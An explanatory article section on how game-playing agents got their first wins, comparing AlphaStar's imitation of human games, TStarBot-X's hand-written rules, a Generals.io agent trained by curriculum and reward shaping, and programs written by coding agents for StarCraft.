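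### Human games before any reward

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Its neural network learned to predict each player's next action from what that player had seen and done so far. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before it had received any reward.

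Copying people largely removes the problem of getting a first win. In the earlier estimate, an agent that had to make five correct choices by chance won one game in 100,000. If copying people lets it make each choice correctly 70% of the time, it gets all five right in 17% of its games. The agent learns from the recordings how to gather resources, along with everything else a win requires.

Recordings of human games also contain information that a mineral count lacks. When a player scouts an early attack and delays a new base, the recording includes both the sighting and the response, so the network can learn to connect them. However, it can only learn responses that people make fairly often.

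After this stage, AlphaStar learned from the outcome reward, but the human games still influenced it in two ways. AlphaStar was penalized more the further its action probabilities moved from those of the imitating agent. It also received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a randomly chosen human game. Each strategy listed the first 20 units and buildings the player had made, as well as the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game.

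Vinyals and colleagues compared two build orders by edit distance, the fewest additions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other. Suppose the human's order is worker, worker, barracks, new base. An agent that builds a second barracks instead of the new base is at a distance of one.

These extra rewards are intermediate proxies too. They are more informative than a mineral count, because a build order includes when to expand. But the sampled strategy didn't depend on the current opponent, so an agent could be rewarded for expanding early when a rush was coming. Training limited this problem by activating each kind of extra reward only a quarter of the time, and by having AlphaStar also practise without any sampled strategy, which is how it later played on the public ladder.

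### What happened without the human games

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment, with Protoss playing Protoss on one map. They report Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss and a program that never acts is rated 0.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in player | 418 |
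| Elite built-in player (level 7) | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with sampled human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in player. By the usual formula, its rating implies a score of about 70% against an opponent that does nothing, counting a draw as half a win. These agents could train for up to 10 billion steps. If each step is one decision, that is about six million ten-minute games, and 17 times as many decisions as the 2017 agents had. AlphaStar's network and training methods were also much better than those of 2017, so weak networks and short training don't fully explain the exploration problem.

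Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points. The agent could already win games, so a lack of early wins can't explain the small gain. More likely, it had the other exploration problem, in which an agent gives up strategies it doesn't yet play well, such as using aircraft. Penalizing departures from human play keeps the agent trying those strategies, and this added 380 points. Sampled strategies added another 140.

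Human play therefore provided the exploration that resource rewards were meant to provide. It got the agent to its first wins and then kept it trying different strategies, which a resource reward would not do. But the experiment didn't include an agent with a resource reward, so it doesn't show how far a well-designed reward would have got the agent.

### Learning from the result when the opponent is hidden

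During training, AlphaStar's value function, which the agent doesn't need in a real match, also received the opponent's observations.

The earlier expansion example shows why this helps. Expanding wins 30% of games against a rush and 60% against an economic opponent, while delaying wins 60% and 45%. Suppose the agent currently expands half the time. With no draws, an accurate value function that knows the opponent's plan gives these values:

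| | Opponent rushes | Opponent builds an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| After expanding | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Change | −0.30 | +0.15 |

The value changes as soon as the agent expands, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the result. While playing, it can't tell the two kinds of game apart, so training averages the changes over both. If a third of the opponents rush, the average is zero, which is correct because expanding and delaying are then equally good. If a scout sees something that raises the chance of a rush to one half, the average is −0.075, and the agent learns to delay after such a sighting. The outcome reward can therefore teach the agent to weigh hidden possibilities correctly without any reward for resources.

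This arrangement helps less with scouting, because discovering a rush doesn't change the opponent's plan. A shaping potential that includes that plan has the same limitation.

In tests against fixed opponents, agents won 82% of their games on average when the value function had the opponent's information and 22% when it didn't. Vinyals and colleagues also changed how training assigns credit. An earlier decision gets credit for what actually happened as long as the agent's later actions are at least as good as expected. From the first later action that is worse than expected, training uses the value function's estimate instead of the actual result. A good expansion can then keep its credit even if the agent blunders and loses its army two minutes later. The change in credit assignment raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

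### Opponents that look for weaknesses

An agent that trains only against its current self may stop rushing and then forget how to defend against a rush. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained this way reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against older versions. But it won only 46% of its games on average against the past version it found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the other agent.

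AlphaStar's league therefore contained three kinds of agent. The main agents, one for each race, played 35% of their games against themselves and most of the rest against frozen copies from earlier in training. The more often a copy beat them, the more often they played it. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Exploiters occasionally restarted from the imitating agent to look for new weaknesses.

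If a main agent starts expanding early in every game, an exploiter can learn to rush it, and the main agent then loses games until it learns to defend. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

DeepMind trained the full league of 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 of Google's specialised chips for each agent. The final agents won 61 of 90 games on the public ladder and ranked above 99.8% of players. In October 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

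### Weak scouting and unusual rushes

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that fits the ROA-Star team's criticism of AlphaStar's scouting. A human player's worker went into the fog and didn't come out on the other side. A person would conclude that the worker was still there, but AlphaStar tended to ignore it. AlphaStar then lost to an attack by workers and Spine Crawlers, defensive buildings that Zerg workers can turn into.

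Han and colleagues also counted what AlphaStar built in its published games. In Zerg against Zerg, it built only four kinds of unit besides workers. This could mean it didn't adapt to its opponents, but they point out that a good player may not need more variety in that match-up.

AlphaStar could have a serious weakness despite its ladder rating. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say matches played this way don't directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit it over repeated games. As in the expansion example, a player also loses little by not looking for an attack that few opponents try.

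AlphaStar did respond to some of what it saw. People who went through its games found that it moved suitable units to meet attacks it had seen coming, and that it sometimes checked for a particular building. Some critics still argued that this kind of training can't produce real strategy, because the agent never calculates how the opponent would reply to each of its options. But a network can learn to make such calculations, or something equivalent, if they help it win. The limit would then be the number of games and the size of the network. AlphaStar's results don't settle the argument, but the weakness remained after 44 days of league training.

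### Writing the responses by hand

Han and colleagues at Tencent built an agent, TStarBot-X, using AlphaStar's approach but far less computing power. It played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. It first imitated 309,571 human games, then learned from the same kinds of reward as AlphaStar, using 288 GPUs for 33 days.

When the researchers copied AlphaStar's league on this scale, the agents settled on a few kinds of unit within five days. The researchers then fine-tuned six copies of the imitating agent on games with particular units or strategies, such as rushing with workers, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. This produced a much wider range of opponents.

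Han and colleagues also wrote some responses to the opponent by hand. For example, Hydralisks are effective against Mutalisks, a flying unit. To train Hydralisks, a Zerg player must upgrade the main base and then construct a special building. During exploration, an agent that sees signs of Mutalisks might upgrade its base only once in thousands of steps, so training has little chance to connect the upgrade with winning. Han and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the agent to upgrade in these situations. They report that without such rules, the agent failed to discover many important strategies.

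Like a new base, the upgrade uses resources now, and its value depends on what the opponent is planning. Even with this much computing power, human games and the outcome reward weren't enough to teach it, so the designers had to supply the answer.

Han and colleagues also tried keeping the rewards for following human strategies active all the time, instead of the usual quarter of the time. The agent improved much more slowly over two days of training than it did with the usual setting. They also changed its mix of opponents in this test, so the rewards may not be the only cause.

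TStarBot-X won every game against a player from the diamond league, and nine of ten against two players from the master league, which is one league below grandmaster. The two master players specialised in other races but had to play Zerg, which probably made them weaker than usual. Han and colleagues say that the agent was still not good at scouting.

### An agent that started close to the enemy

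In Generals.io, each player has a base called the general and wins by capturing the other player's. Armies are numbers on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each turn lasts half a second, and in it a player can move either half the units in a cell or all but one of them to a neighbouring cell. If enemy units are there, the two armies cancel one for one. Players see only their own cells and the cells around them.

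The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* started from a random network and trained only by playing against its current self, with no discounting of the game's result.

On a normal map the generals are at least 17 steps apart, and the researchers found that an untrained agent captured the enemy general too rarely to begin learning. An army that picks one of four directions at random on every move would make four correct moves in a row about once in 256 attempts, and 17 in a row about once in 17 billion. The chance falls quickly with distance, though this calculation exaggerates the difficulty because an army can also arrive by a longer route.

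The researchers therefore began with the generals only 2–6 steps apart. They increased the distance in four stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and 17–28 steps. The agent moved on to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

A sequence of progressively harder tasks like this is called a curriculum. It lets the agent win early in training without rewarding anything but winning. Early games are presumably also shorter, which makes it easier to work out which moves led to the win. When the generals are close, attacking at once is probably the best strategy, so the agent may learn habits that are wrong on a larger map. Training can correct these habits because the last stage is the real game with its real reward. If an agent learns to hoard under a resource reward, training won't correct the hoarding in this way unless the designer removes that reward.

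The training method halved the time each round took by skipping decisions that were less useful for learning. From each batch, it kept the 25% with the largest difference, positive or negative, between what happened and what the value function predicted. Many of the skipped decisions came from games that one side had practically won.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It went 189–67 against a player the community regards as the best ever, and 32–18 against the other top-rated human. It is less certain that the agent was stronger than the second player, since an equally strong player would do that well about 3% of the time.

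StarCraft II is much harder to learn from scratch than Generals.io. A Generals.io player chooses among at most 4,761 moves at each step, while AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions. The Generals.io player also starts with an army that grows by itself. If two StarCraft bases were side by side, armies would have less distance to cover, but an untrained agent would still have to gather resources, construct the right buildings and train soldiers. A StarCraft curriculum might have to start with games in which both players already have armies, then gradually remove those armies in later games.

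The Generals.io agent also had more training than the AlphaStar agent that was trained without human data. Its published settings imply about 40 billion turns of self-play, or more than 600 years at normal speed, while the AlphaStar agent had at most 10 billion steps. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the game and how much from the curriculum and the extra training.

### Castles, new bases and a public scoreboard

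Generals.io has its own version of the decision to expand. The map contains neutral castles, each guarded by 40 to 50 units, and a player loses that many units capturing one. The castle then produces one unit every two turns, so the player recovers the loss after 80 to 100 turns, or 40 to 50 seconds. As with a new base, the player is weaker until then and has to choose a time when the opponent can't take advantage.

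The new StarCraft base in the earlier calculation took 160 seconds to return the resources spent on it. But the bigger difference between the games is that Generals.io has a public scoreboard, which always shows each player's total land and army. If a player's army suddenly drops by 45 units without a fight, the opponent can tell that the player has almost certainly spent them on a castle. In StarCraft, the opponent would have to scout the right place to discover a new base.

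The scoreboard also shows how fast the opponent is growing. Every 50 turns, a player gains one unit for each ordinary cell, 25 from the general and 25 from each castle. A player with 30 ordinary cells therefore gains 55 units without a castle and 80 with one. The agent's network received the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 turns, so it could learn such calculations without scouting. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about StarCraft, where two opponents with very different plans can look the same.

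The scoreboard doesn't show where the enemy general is or where an attack will come from. To check whether the network had learned to infer the general's position, the researchers divided the map into 64 squares and found the square that one part of the network weighted most heavily. After the agent had met the enemy but before it had seen the general, the general was in that square 32% of the time, and in that square or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The network seems to have learned to estimate the general's position without a separate opponent model or a reward for accurate guesses. The researchers didn't test whether the agent used this estimate to choose its moves.

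### Did shaping still help?

The agent's 2025 predecessor did use shaping. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes training it first to imitate 16,320 human games and then to play against earlier versions of itself. Straka and Schmid added potential-based shaping, in which the potential depended on the agent's land, army and castles relative to the opponent's. The agent with shaping won 71.9% of its games against the one without.

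The agent without shaping spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could defend against. With shaping, the agent built up an advantage first and avoided unnecessary risks. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the unshaped agent was over-aggressive because it hadn't trained far enough, not because the outcome reward favours that style of play. The final version, which also trained against a wider population of agents, reached the top 25 human players after 36 hours of training on one GPU.

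*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison without human games, on a smaller map. Four runs had only the outcome reward, and four also had shaping with the potential

Φ = 0.3 · log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(l/l′)/log 1.3

Here a and l are the agent's army and land, and a′ and l′ are the opponent's. Each fraction stays between −1 and 1, and the potential is zero when the game ends.

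This potential initially penalizes capturing castles. Suppose both players have 200 units and 40 cells, and the agent loses 45 units capturing a castle. The army term falls by more than the land term rises, so the potential drops by about 0.13. The agent recovers this loss later, but early in training it has a reason to avoid castles, just as a reward for unspent minerals discourages new bases. The 2025 potential counted castles directly and gave them the largest weight.

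On average, the runs with shaping started slightly behind and then moved ahead. After 24 hours they led by 150 Elo and won 75% of direct games, but by 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90 Elo and the win rate to 65%. At that point two of the four pairs were level, while the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

Shaping gave these agents a head start, as we would expect if it works like a first guess at the value function. It is less clear whether the lead would disappear completely with more training. The researchers expect it to shrink further, but they didn't train a shaped agent for as long as the final agent, which trained on roughly ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison. The large differences between pairs also make the 71.9% from 2025 harder to interpret, because Straka and Schmid compared only one agent of each kind. The 2026 agent, trained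 without shaping, beat its shaped predecessor 22–1, losing only when its connection failed, but it also had a different network and much more training.

### Programs written by language models

A large language model can also write a program that plays StarCraft instead of controlling the units itself. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents (language models that can write and run software) a description of the game, access to its basic controls and an empty file. Each agent worked alone for one session and decided for itself what to test and when to stop. The finished program then played 16 games, without help from the language model, on maps or starting conditions that the agent hadn't seen.

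These agents learn from more than a win or a loss because they can investigate why a game went as it did. One program won a game after 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. Because the win came so close to the limit, the coding agent played the same game again and recorded more information. It found that the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so its army wandered instead of searching for them. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the next win took 67% less time. A reinforcement learning agent would have received +1 for the slow win and might have needed many more games to discover the problem.

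The programs improved quickly from one generation of models to the next. Against the elite built-in player (level 7 of 10), programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, and those by the newer Claude Fable 5 won 59% on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs for this level, which won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games. Against the level 10 player, which cheats, Fable 5's programs lost every game, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12 games.

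All these opponents follow scripts, and Huang and Xiao didn't test the programs against people, so we can't tell from the results whether a program can respond to a hidden plan it hasn't faced before. Liu and colleagues' agent had already beaten level 10 regularly with a single tactic.

### How each system got its first wins

None of these systems relied on a reward for gathering resources to get started. Where the table lists human knowledge as the source of a coding agent's early wins, that is an inference based on how much human writing language models learn from.

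| System | Reward | Human games | Source of early wins | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Result, plus following sampled human strategies | 971,000 | Imitation | 384 Google chips for 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| TStarBot-X | The same kinds as AlphaStar | 309,571 | Imitation | 288 GPUs for 33 days | 9 of 10 games against master-level players |
| Generals.io agent, 2025 | Result, plus potential-based shaping | 16,320 | Imitation | 1 GPU for 36 hours | Top 25 on the ladder |
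| Generals.io agent, 2026 | Result only | None | Generals placed close together | 4 GPUs for 7 days | 189–67 and 32–18 against the top two humans |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | None; the coding agent studies its trial games | None supplied | Human knowledge in the language model, then trial games | One session per program | 5 to 16 of 16 games against level 10 |

Of the two agents with the best results against people, AlphaStar used about 600 times as many chip-hours as the 2026 Generals.io agent, although the chips differed and AlphaStar had to learn three races. A fast simulator accounts for much of the difference, since one GPU can run over 40 million turns of Generals.io per second. StarCraft researchers have to run the full commercial game, so tens of billions of practice decisions take far more computation, and the researchers have a stronger reason to start from human play.
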